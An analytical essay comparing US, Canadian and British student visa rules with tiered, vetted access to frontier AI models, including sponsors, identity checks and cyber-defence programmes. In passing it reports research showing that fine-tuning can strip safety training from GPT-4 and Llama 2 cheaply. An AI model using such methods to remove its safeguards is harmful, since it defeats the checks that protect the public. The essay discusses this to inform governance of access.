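# Student visas as a model for conditional access to frontier AI

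## What a student visa controls and what access to an AI model means

Student visa systems are the rules countries use to admit foreign nationals to study. Canada and the United States both admit a student for a stated purpose, at a government-approved school, for a limited time, and require the school to report on the student afterwards. The permission lapses if the student stops studying, and the government can revoke it.

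Companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) face a similar problem. A model that helps a security engineer find flaws in software can also help a thief find them, and the company often can't tell which of the two is using it. One response is conditional access, in which permission to use a model depends on who the user is, what the use is, how long it lasts and what someone reports about it. The company or a government can withdraw that permission.

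### One student, two countries

Take a student who wants a bachelor's degree in engineering and applies in both countries.

In the United States, a student first applies to a federally certified school. If the school accepts them, one of its officials sends them a Form I-20. According to *Student Process Steps*, a guide from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the form is a paper record of the student's entry in SEVIS, the government database in which schools record and update each foreign student's status. The student then pays a SEVIS fee and attends an interview at a US embassy or consulate, where a consular officer decides whether they qualify for a visa.

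The visa gets the student only as far as the border, where a Customs and Border Protection officer checks them against SEVIS and makes the final decision on whether to admit them. The officer can send a doubtful case to a second inspection. If papers are missing, the officer may admit the student temporarily, but a student who then fails to supply them loses their status. An admitted student receives a Form I-94, which records the class of admission and the authorised stay. For academic students, whose class is F-1, the form usually shows "D/S" (duration of status) instead of an end date, which means they may stay as long as they keep to the conditions. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security tried to replace this with a fixed period of at most four years for most students, but a federal judge struck the rule down in November (Rahman, 2026, *Judge Strikes Down Trump's New Visa Limit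 on Foreign Students*).

A student who doesn't turn up by the programme's start date can lose their SEVIS record straight away. A student who finishes the programme has 60 days to leave, unless they transfer to another certified school, qualify for further training or change status.

In Canada, too, a student first needs a place at a school, which must be a designated learning institution (DLI), meaning one approved to host foreign students. Besides the school's letter of acceptance, most applicants need a letter from the province or territory confirming that it has a place for them under the year's cap. According to the Government of Canada's *Provincial attestation letter or territorial attestation letter*, master's and doctoral students at public institutions have not needed this second letter since January 2026. (Quebec issues its own certificate.) The engineering student is an undergraduate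 and so needs the letter.

The government then checks the acceptance with the school. Under the Government of Canada's *Immigration and Refugee Protection Regulations* (2002), a college or university has 10 days to confirm, on request, that it accepted the applicant, and an officer cannot issue the permit without that confirmation. The student must also have enough money for tuition, living costs and travel without working in Canada. An officer can still refuse an application that meets these requirements. The Government of Canada's *We process your study permit application* includes two grounds for refusal that depend on the officer's judgement, which are doubt that study is the applicant's main purpose and doubt that the applicant will leave at the end of their stay.

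An approved applicant gets a "letter of introduction" to carry to the border, plus a visitor visa or an electronic travel authorisation if their nationality requires one. A sample letter that Coast Mountain College posts for its students states that it does not authorise anyone to enter or remain in Canada, and that the border officer makes that decision. The student receives the study permit only on arrival.

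A student with a permit must stay enrolled at the school it names and actively pursue the programme. Under the Government of Canada's *Study permit conditions*, an authorised break can last at most 150 days, and a permit may also set the level of study, whether the student may work, and the date on which they must stop studying. A student needs a new permit to move to another college or university. An officer can demand proof of compliance if they suspect a breach or as part of a random check. The permit ends 90 days after the student completes the programme, on the day they otherwise cease to be enrolled, on cancellation, or on its expiry date, whichever comes first. An officer must renew the permit if the student applies before it expires, has kept the conditions, and still meets the requirements. Someone who breaks a condition must generally wait six months before they can have another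 permit.

### Visa, status and permit

People often use "student visa" to mean this whole arrangement, but the visa itself is only a small part of it. Under the US regulation, which Pomona College quotes in its advice to foreign students, the period for which a visa is valid "has no relation" to how long border officers may let its holder stay. A student whose visa expires in their second year can therefore continue studying. A student who drops out a week after arriving has broken the terms of their stay, even if their visa is still valid.

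That student has lost status, the legal standing that a person acquires on admission and keeps by doing what they came to do. Canada puts the conditions in a separate document, the study permit, and its immigration department, IRCC, tells applicants in *Do I need a permit to study in Canada?* that the permit is not a travel document. A study permit does not always confer status, since the Canadian regulations describe some people who receive one without thereby becoming temporary residents.

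The distinction carries over surprisingly well to AI models. A password or an access key is something like a visa, since it lets a customer send a request to the provider. Status corresponds to whether the provider still serves the account, and the permit corresponds to the account's terms (which models, which uses, until when). A company can replace a leaked key without vetting the customer again, or remove one dangerous capability and leave the account otherwise open. Arguments about "cutting off access" get muddled when people don't say whether they mean the key, the account's status or its terms.

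### Who holds the machine

A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) define a grant of access by which part of the model is shared (such as its outputs or its weights), how that part can be used (sampling answers, inspecting, fine-tuning, modifying) and who receives it. For a comparison with visas, the most important fact about any grant is where the file is stored.

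When someone types into a chat page, the provider's computers run the model and send back text. An application programming interface (API) works the same way, except that the user's own software sends the requests. Both are forms of hosted access, meaning that the model file stays on the provider's computers. An API complicates matters because the customer may build a product on it and serve thousands of people who have no direct contact with the provider. The provider may be a different company from the model's developer. Google's cloud offers Anthropic's Claude models, and according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models in use, Google applies its own abuse monitoring there.

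Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples that the user chooses. A provider can offer it through an API, which lets the user change the model's behaviour without holding the model file. This is a riskier kind of hosting. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point to work by Zhan and colleagues, who used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove GPT-4's safety training. But Toh and Jain also note that the provider can detect such an attack and revoke the customer's access.

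The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights and run the model on their own machine. A company that hosts a model can monitor use, limit its rate, close accounts, update safeguards or retire the model. Toh and Jain observe that a developer loses all these powers over a copy once somebody has downloaded it. Safety training doesn't replace them, because users can remove it. In one experiment Toh and Jain cite, Lermen and colleagues removed it from an open-weight Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for under $200 of computing.

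Some arrangements fall in between, such as encrypted weights that need a secret key or software licences that expire. Shevlane (2022) reviewed several of them in *Structured Access* and judged that software is hard to control on somebody else's computer, partly because the developer cannot watch what the user does.

### Structured access

Shevlane's chapter is the main source for the idea of hosting a model and controlling its use. Shevlane treats a model as both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer who releases the model file gives away both, while one who hosts the model can let people use it in certain ways without giving them a copy.

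Shevlane argues that no partial release of information can allow a model's good uses while preventing the bad ones. One example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot prone to offensive replies. The researchers released the model but held back the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it in full.

Structured access therefore needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the system, for what, when and how. Controls on modification and reproduction stop the user from getting around use controls by altering the model or building another like it. OpenAI's early use controls for GPT-3 followed a method similar to an immigration officer's. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe (extracting keywords), banned others (spam), and judged a middle group case by case (social media posts).

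Hosted access resembles admitting a visitor, because the user reaches the model on the provider's computers, under conditions, and the provider can end the access. Handing over weights resembles an export, because the model leaves the provider's computers and the provider has to rely on the recipient's promises. The visitor comparison is imperfect because a student crosses a border and lives under the host country's laws, while the user of a hosted model may stay in another country and only exchange text with it.

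American export law draws a line in roughly the same place, though lawyers dispute how firmly. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recounts how the question became urgent in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Claude models, an order it lifted on 30 June. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that export controls fit weights most cleanly and that it is far from clear that remote use of a model is an export at all. The House of Representatives had passed a bill that January to extend the law to remote access to controlled technology, which suggests that many legislators thought the law did not already cover it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a prompt and its answer as a release of the model's technology. The government's best reply, which the essay also sets out, is that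 users can train their own model on enough of another model's answers, a process called distillation, which would let them take away some of what the original model can do if it works well.

### Where the comparison comes from

Repeated searches found no published proposal to govern AI access with rules modeled on student visas. The comparison is an analysis, and no government or company has adopted it as a plan.

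The proposals most similar to the student visa comparison come from AI policy. For models that are good at cyberattack and defence, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends that developers open low-risk capabilities to everyone, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous by default to all but a few chosen defenders. Toh and Jain sort access by purpose into learning, exploration and frontier work. They would allow anonymous use for learning and limit frontier work to vetted organisations. Public bodies would run the tiers, which makes their scheme closer to immigration control than most. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has also compared AI to immigration, but with the models as the migrants instead of the users. At Davos in 2026 he described AIs as millions of immigrants who travel at the speed of light and need no visas, The Christian Post reported.

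Seven parts of the student systems have a recognisable counterpart in access to a model.

| Part | In the student systems | Counterpart for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | A certified school or DLI accepts the student and answers for them | An employer, university or approved partner company vouches for its users |
| Vetting | Interview, proof of funds, confirmation of acceptance, check at the border | Checks on identity, organisation and intended work before access begins |
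| Nationality | Citizenship decides which travel documents the student needs | Limits by the user's citizenship or location |
| Purpose and level | A named school, a programme and sometimes a level of study | Approved uses and a tier of capability, with a safety classifier (a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests and answers) |
| Time | Duration of status in the US, an expiry date in Canada | An end date for access, with a new check at renewal |
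| Reporting | SEVIS updates in the US, school compliance reports in Canada | Usage logs, and reports from sponsors to the provider or a government |
| Withdrawal | Termination of a SEVIS record, cancellation of a permit | Closing an account, revoking a key or removing one capability |

The rows do not show who makes each decision. The engineering student needs separate approvals from a school, a visa officer and a border officer, and none of them can give another's approval. A company that hosts a model can make all three decisions itself, under rules it wrote. Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers, and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules instead. On this view, publishing the weights would not share out that power, because each user would be free to use the model as they like but would have no say over how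 anyone else uses it. That seems right, but the institutions to set those rules still have to be built. Four years later, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found that laboratories were still setting terms of access ad hoc. It asked who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what recourse people have if a decision goes against them.

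## Schools and organisations that vouch for the applicant

The school's approval is the first of the three the engineering student needs, and the officers who give the other two rely on it. A consular officer meets the applicant once and can't easily judge whether they can handle the coursework, and the government has no one in class to notice when a student stops attending. A school can do both, so Canada and the United States have given schools part of the work of immigration control, which means the two governments now have to supervise the schools.

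### How a school gets the right to host

In the United States, a school seeks certification from the Student and Exchange Visitor Program, the unit of Immigration and Customs Enforcement that runs SEVIS. The school must show that it is a genuine, operating institution with the premises, staff and money to teach what it offers. It also names the employees who may issue the Form I-20 and update students' records. These "designated school officials" must be US citizens or permanent residents. The programme reviews each certification every two years and can withdraw it.

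In Canada, provinces and territories designate the schools, most of them under standards agreed with the federal immigration department, IRCC, which decides on the permits. Until late 2024, IRCC had no legal power to make a school report on its students, according to the government's explanation published with Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Immigration and Refugee Protection Regulations (Designated Learning Institutions)* (2024). If a school ignored IRCC's requests, IRCC still had to issue permits to the students the school had accepted. Forged acceptance letters were also hard to catch, because only the school knew whether a letter was real and no regulation required it to answer.

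IRCC began checking letters with schools in December 2023 under temporary instructions, and the 2024 regulations (SOR/2024-219) made the check permanent. If a school misses the 10-day deadline for confirming an acceptance, IRCC returns the application unprocessed, with the fee, so the applicant bears the delay for a slow registrar. The minister can extend the deadline, but only for causes such as a power failure, a natural disaster or a strike. The check itself is cheap. The government expected about 860,000 letters in the first year and allowed three minutes for each, which comes to roughly 43,000 hours of staff time across the country's schools. (Its first draft had assumed that the time would fall to 30 seconds, and commenters objected.)

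The same regulations let the federal government punish schools. An officer can examine a school on suspicion, because of past failures, or at random. If the school made all reasonable efforts to comply, or failed while acting in good faith, the process ends. Otherwise the officer sends a preliminary finding with reasons and a recommended length of suspension, and the school has 30 days to reply in writing. The minister considers how often and how seriously the school failed and whether it cooperated, then decides between issuing a warning and putting the school on a public suspension list for up to 12 months. While a school is on the list, IRCC returns every new application that names it. Some provinces supported the new power, while others worried that Ottawa was intruding on education, which is a provincial responsibility.

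Confirming an acceptance letter with the school proves only that the school accepted the applicant, and a school that sells places will confirm every letter it has sold.

### When the sponsor is the problem

Tri-Valley University in Pleasanton, California, had US certification but sold places. When federal agents raided it in January 2011, it had around 1,500 foreign students, most of them from India, who were paying tuition for papers that kept them in status and allowed many of them to work. The university had recorded more than half of them as living in a single apartment in Sunnyvale. The raid suddenly left the students without a sponsor. Some had known what they were buying and others said the school had deceived them, but immigration agents had no quick way to tell them apart and fitted some with ankle monitors. In 2014 a jury convicted the university's founder, Susan Xiao-Ping Su,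 on 31 counts, and a judge sentenced her to sixteen and a half years in prison and ordered her to forfeit $5.6 million.

The government trusted Tri-Valley when it should have stopped it. The Harvard case of 2025 shows the opposite danger, that a government will revoke a sponsor's certification to gain leverage in a wider dispute. In April the Department of Homeland Security demanded records of foreign students' conduct from Harvard. It judged the university's answer inadequate and on 22 May revoked its certification with immediate effect. About 6,800 foreign students, more than a quarter of Harvard's enrolment, would have had to transfer or lose their status, although the department had not accused them individually of breaking any condition. Harvard sued the next day, and federal judge Allison Burroughs blocked the revocation within hours. The department then switched to its ordinary procedure,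 which gave Harvard 30 days to respond to a notice. In June the judge issued a preliminary injunction that kept the certification in force while the case continued.

The United Kingdom leaves less to an official's judgement. Its Home Office has tested each student sponsor every year against three thresholds: fewer than 10% of the applicants it sponsors may be refused a visa, at least 90% of those who get a visa must enrol, and at least 85% must complete the course. In May 2025 the government proposed to tighten each threshold by five percentage points. A university can work out in advance whether it will pass, and a minister would struggle to fail one that meets the thresholds. But a university can also improve its refusal rate by avoiding even strong applicants from countries whose citizens the Home Office often refuses. These tests alone would not have caught Tri-Valley either, because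 a school that writes its own attendance records can report perfect enrolment and completion.

Canada's rules do the most to protect students when their sponsor is punished. A suspension stops new applications, but students already at the school can renew their permits to finish their programme. If a school closes, drops the programme, loses its designation or goes on the suspension list, its students may start at another school as soon as they have applied for a new permit. Students who want to move for other reasons must wait for the permit. The wait means extra tuition, travel and lost earnings for students who change schools. The government put these costs at C$676 million over ten years, out of C$746 million for the whole package. It had no data on how many students switch and relied on assumptions, so the total is uncertain, but it seems safe to say that tying a person to one sponsor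 costs far more than checking acceptance letters.

A company that lets organisations vouch for users of a powerful model could copy the Canadian design fairly directly. It would stop accepting new users from a suspended sponsor and let existing users who had done nothing wrong move to another sponsor.

### The AI companies' partners

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organisations an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable tool. The launch partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and in June it added about 150 more from over 15 countries. By then, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to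 Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Anthropic chooses Glasswing's partners, and says it does so based on how much damage an attack on them would do. For most partners, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New organisations must also meet security requirements before they get access. This is a reasonable way to ration a defensive tool, but it is quite unlike certifying a school, which depends on whether the school can be trusted to supervise other people. Glasswing's main test is whether an organisation has something worth protecting, and a power company can easily pass it while being careless about which employees use the model.

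The criterion also leaves a lot of room for discretion. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months for access. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, and no company can hand-pick that many.

Security firms are one way to reach more of them. OpenAI's programme for this is called Daybreak, and OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Cloudflare among its members. A firm fills in an interest form, and OpenAI contacts it if its work is "a good fit". The public page, OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, gives no threshold for applicants to measure themselves against, and it warns that applying guarantees neither a place nor access to a model.

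A Daybreak partner such as CrowdStrike is more like a hospital laboratory, which runs the test and sends back the result, than like a school that lets students use the equipment. Only the partner has access to the models. It agrees the limits of each job with the customer, reviews the findings and hands over the results. Anthropic set up the same arrangement for its own partners in August. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour happens when a user can talk to the model directly and try to steer it. Somebody who receives only a list of suggested patches can do much less harm.

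Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the safety classifiers for approved security work. Under its October 2026 terms, an approved firm can apply to serve customers in two ways. Its own staff can use the model and deliver finished work, or it can sell a defensive product whose users cannot direct the model. Anthropic isn't yet taking applications for products that would let customers prompt the model themselves. Schools' most important power in the student visa system is to bring in people they choose, but this programme doesn't let approved firms do the same with their customers.

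Access extends to a partner's staff, so the employer is the closest equivalent to a school. Individuals can apply only for the lowest of the three tiers, so anyone who wants a higher tier needs to go through an organisation. The organisation's administrator chooses who gets a seat, up to 75 people in the middle tier and 25 in the top tier, and can add only members of the team named in the application.

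For the middle tier, the employer must attest that it does background checks, controls the devices its staff use and replaces access keys at least every seven days. In-house and government teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. A firm that provides a managed service to customers must name a company officer who signs off. Some of this is self-certification, which has the weakness that Tri-Valley exposed. However, Anthropic also asks the middle tier for outside evidence and prefers sources it can check independently, such as public registries.

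The sanctions are blunter than Canada's. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its seat limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit, including those of people who did nothing wrong. Harvard faced the same problem on a larger scale, though here an administrator can fix it in minutes. An organisation that serves customers without approval can be removed from the programme.

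### The government helps to choose

Glasswing began as one company's list. On 2 June 2026, the day Anthropic announced the expansion, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the federal government a role in drawing up such lists. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of how good AI models are at cyber operations, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", and to design a voluntary framework for sharing those models. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it, and can work with the government to select those partners.

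The order sets no criteria for a trusted partner beyond the purpose of early access, which is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Nor does it specify what a partner owes in return. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, from Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor, warns that the government may ask partners to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration. Under one clause, this part of the order cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance of models.

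The first test came in late June, before the framework existed, when two White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6, from general release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. OpenAI released the model to around 20 companies on 26 June.

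Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had "shared" their participation with the government. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that the government had approved it. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. The memo is the most telling account because Altman was explaining the arrangement to staff who had to carry it out. If the memo is right, officials were deciding on individual companies as a consular officer decides on individual students, but with no published grounds for refusal.

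OpenAI complied but wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. The restriction was brief. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Officials finished the framework around the order's deadline of 1 August and kept it secret. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. On 4 August officials went through it with more than ten AI companies in a closed meeting. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that only the companies present got the details. Dahlkamp,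 Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported one leaked detail, that open models would be exempt. The text was still unpublished by mid-October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*.

Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that this is a licensing system in all but name. Two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's best models, and Conner thinks every other developer concluded that a request from the White House was not really optional. Reddy describes two subtler pressures in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The test is classified, so a developer has to approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. The government also helps to pick the early users, so taking part becomes a commercial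 advantage. Reddy thinks it unlikely, after the events of June, that a developer would decline and bet that the government won't escalate.

The argument about pressure seems to me only partly right for GPT-5.6. OpenAI said it cooperated because it expected this to bring the broad release sooner, which is a plausible reason of its own.

The secrecy is harder to defend. Classifying the benchmark makes some sense, because a published one might show attackers which abilities to look for, but publishing the rules for choosing partners would not. Conner gives the example of an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic one. A more likely risk is that secrecy favours big companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that they are the ones that have read the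 rules. Would-be partners don't know the rules either, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as one of the most sought-after tickets in corporate America.

Canada's experience suggests that secrecy also leads to worse rules. IRCC published its draft regulations on schools in June 2024 and took comments for 30 days. The draft had no exemption to let students at a suspended school renew their permits. IRCC added one because of those comments.

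### Awards that the institution hasn't cleared

A university is the obvious sponsor for researchers who want a frontier model, and it already sponsors foreign students. AI companies and public bodies now offer academics free seats and credits, but they often award them to a researcher or a team, and the university may have its own rules about what its staff can use. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) uses the term "authorization gap" for the distance between receiving such an award and having permission to use it.

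Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, collected the public terms of 15 access programmes on 19 September 2026 and kept the ten that met criteria fixed in advance. Six came from frontier laboratories, and the rest from a public agency, two universities and a consortium. Two AI-assisted passes, each run without access to the other's results, then coded each programme's documents. Both passes found only three hidden institutional requirements across all ten programmes, contrary to the starting hypothesis that there would be many.

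Nine of the ten programmes stated conditions for applying, but the programmes were vague about what happened after the award. Six did not state how long access lasts. Seven reported no measure of whether anyone used the award or what resulted. Between five and seven, depending on the pass, did not state who is accountable for how the access is used and for the people a researcher adds. The terms of eight or nine did not establish that a researcher could use the award as intended without further action by their institution. This figure is the weakest because it counts unclear cases along with real obstacles and the two passes agreed on only five of the ten programmes.

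The study also follows one award, Lavinda's own, at a US university. The provider had granted a 25-seat workspace for a scientific team. University policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one, so Lavinda wrote to ask whether supervised students could use the workspace with public or unrestricted data. The system opened a ticket, but eighteen days later nobody had answered, asked for documents or named a person who could decide. Lavinda still had no reply when the paper came out.

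The provider can count 25 seats as delivered and the university can count a request as received while no student has permission to log in, so both can believe they have done their part. This is one ticket at one university, reported by the person waiting for the answer, so it can't show how common the problem is.

Student visas mostly avoid this because a named official at the school has to issue the I-20 before the student can apply for a visa, so the school has already agreed by the time the government decides. An AI company could likewise ask for a named university official to approve the intended use before it makes an award. The company would then at least know who had agreed to answer for the students, but the extra step would slow down some researchers. At a university like the one in the study, it might stop them altogether until somebody there took on the job.

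## Checking the applicant's identity, intentions and field of work

A school can't search police or intelligence records, so the officer who decides on the visa or permit has to work out who the applicant is, whether they can pay, and what they really plan to do. Officers can check identity by comparing a passport, a photograph and fingerprints with government records. They can check funds against bank statements and scholarship letters, though some people forge such documents. Intentions are much harder to check because often no document can prove them.

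### Intent to study and intent to leave

Under US law, an F-1 student must have a home abroad that they don't intend to give up, and must be coming only to study. Under section 214(b) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, the visa officer presumes that the applicant wants to immigrate until the applicant shows otherwise. Applicants can't prove what they will want several years later, so officers rely on indirect signs, such as family and job prospects at home, or whether the course makes sense given what the applicant studied before. This puts young people with no property or career at a disadvantage, even if they are honest about their plans.

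Canada's test is slightly less strict than the US one. The officer must believe that the student will leave when the authorised stay ends, but the law allows an applicant to hope for permanent residence later. An applicant who admits to that hope may well be refused a US visa but still get a Canadian study permit.

The State Department's *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities* lists 3,010,544 findings under section 214(b) in fiscal 2024 and only 11,910 as overcome, or about 0.4%. These figures cover every kind of temporary visa, including tourist visas, and can count the same person more than once. According to HSToday's summary of an earlier Government Accountability Office audit, officers refused about 2.8 million temporary visa applications in fiscal 2017, more than 90% of them because the applicant didn't qualify for the visa. Only 1,338 refusals were due to the president's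 entry restrictions, which had received far more attention.

It's hard to know how well visa officers judge intent, because the government can find out when someone they admitted overstays, but nobody finds out when someone they refused would have studied and gone home. An AI company likewise can't tell whether a user it turned away would have caused harm. Both have a reason to gradually refuse more people, since only mistaken approvals can embarrass them.

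Not all of these tests carry over to AI. Using a hosted model doesn't involve entering a country, so intent to leave has no real counterpart. Proof of funds has no close counterpart either. Intent to use the model for the stated purpose does carry over, and it's at least as hard to judge as a student's plans.

### Applicants in sensitive subjects

Some applicants pass the ordinary tests and still worry a government because of what they would learn. In the United States, a consular officer who sees that a planned course touches a listed technology, such as missile guidance or advanced computing, can refer the case to Washington. Security agencies then check the applicant before the officer decides. (Rules on "deemed exports", which limit what foreign students may see once they are in the laboratory, are a separate control.)

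In May 2020 President Trump added a broader rule, Proclamation 10043, which the White House presented as a way to stop China from using graduate students to steal technology. It bars Chinese citizens from entering on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research if they have links to any organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. That strategy is China's effort to acquire foreign technology and put it to military use. The University of Massachusetts (2020) told its applicants that the links can be past or present and include funding, employment, study and research. Undergraduates are exempt.

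An officer applying this rule can refuse an applicant for having studied at certain universities, without finding that the applicant did anything wrong. The proclamation doesn't specify which universities. *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found several key terms undefined, so it estimated the rule's effect under different readings of "military-civil fusion". Unnamed officials had told reporters that 3,000 to 5,000 students could be affected.

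Officials had revoked more than 1,000 visas by September 2020, according to Reuters' *US has canceled more than 1,000 visas for Chinese nationals* (2020). Law and Border, an immigration lawyer's site, puts refusals under Proclamation 10043 at 1,964 in fiscal 2021 and notes that the Biden administration kept enforcing it. Later figures are less clear, because the State Department's 2024 table combines all presidential entry bans. It lists 1,102 ineligibility findings for temporary visas, so Proclamation 10043 can account for at most that many, provided officers recorded its refusals there.

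Vague terms also let consulates interpret the rule differently. China Daily's *Students hit out at US visa refusals* quotes a letter to the secretary of state in which Wendy Wolford, a Cornell vice-provost, complained of "unclear, localized interpretations" of the rule. China Daily is a state newspaper with an obvious interest in the story, but the complaint came from an American university and fits what CSET found.

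### The British scheme

The United Kingdom examines each case through its Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), which covers postgraduate students and researchers in subjects that could help someone develop advanced conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) runs the scheme and clears each applicant for a specific piece of work. Under the FCDO's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, applicants list their previous studies, jobs and published papers, and explain any gaps in employment. They also name two referees, their funders and their supervisor, and describe the research they will do. Students need a new ATAS certificate if their supervisor or course content changes, or if their course will end three months or more late.

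In a written answer (UK Parliament, *China*, 2023), a minister called the scheme "country-agnostic" and gave that as the reason for not publishing decisions by country. That description isn't quite accurate, since citizens of 38 countries don't need a certificate. The scheme is still a much narrower test than 10043, because a graduate of a Chinese military university can get clearance if officials are content with the project. The Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank, found hundreds of scientists with such backgrounds at British universities, working on subjects relevant to weapons of mass destruction. The US would bar them from almost all postgraduate study. The think tank did not accuse them of theft. The published figures don't show whether Britain is admitting people it shouldn't or the US is excluding people who would do no harm.

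The government publishes figures for the whole scheme in its annual reports on strategic export controls. A refusal may not reflect a security concern, because officials also refuse applications that contain false or incomplete information, and they treat an unexplained inconsistency as false information. Outsiders can't check individual decisions. In 2012 the Information Rights Tribunal dismissed an appeal from someone who wanted details of refused applications.

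Universities have also complained about delays. A survey of 1,450 students and staff by the Russell Group, which represents large research universities, found that student applications took an average of 53 working days, against a target of 30. Times Higher Education's *PhD students ‘shunning UK over tardy security checks’* (2023) reported that some doctoral candidates went elsewhere. Processing times have since improved. According to a minister's figures reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025), 670 of the 33,945 applications received between 1 January and 13 November 2025 took more than 30 working days.

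That is only 2%, but these applicants had almost no way to find out what was happening. Westminster Brief's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* reproduces a Commons debate from January 2026 in which the MP Wendy Chamberlain described delays of up to six months and a single email address for all questions. One of her constituents, a Syrian academic at St Andrews, lost his father while his checks were under way. He would have had to restart his visa and ATAS applications if he left the country, and he missed the funeral. When Chamberlain's office rang the Foreign Office helpline, the person who answered didn't know what ATAS was. The Foreign Office eventually expedited the case and finished it in about 14 days, well inside its target.

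Seema Malhotra, the minister who replied, defended careful vetting by arguing that sensitive knowledge can't be recovered once someone has shared it. That is a good reason to check applicants before access starts, but it doesn't explain why they can't find out where their cases stand.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI faced a similar problem in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledged that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" can be innocent or malicious, and that restrictions meant to stop attackers had long hindered honest work. OpenAI responded with a pilot programme that relaxed some restrictions for people and organisations it had reason to trust.

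Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and companies could request access for a team. In April OpenAI said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added higher tiers for people willing to offer further proof that they were security defenders. Users in the top tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse security work less often. It could also analyse a compiled program without its source code, which is how specialists study malware. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a shift from restricting what models do towards verifying who uses them.

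In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria", as few arbitrary decisions as possible, and checks like those banks run on new customers. It has only partly kept this promise. In the programme, now called Daybreak (a name that also covers the partner network), OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Unlike a passport check, assessing that ability requires human judgement.

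Daybreak's two trusted tiers differ a great deal in what they unlock. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models carried out requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws together, when it tested them in August.

| Access | Who can apply now | Model tested in August | Advanced requests completed |
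|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Blue removes a layer of automatic blocking, which helps with everyday defensive work, but the model still refuses nearly all of the hardest requests. So an individual who proves their identity gets a more convenient tool but almost none of the most dangerous capability. To get that, they need an employer that OpenAI has approved, and the newest specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, also requires a separate approval. This order seems sensible, because a passport check helps OpenAI identify who is responsible for misuse but can't rule out that someone with a genuine passport and no record is planning a crime.

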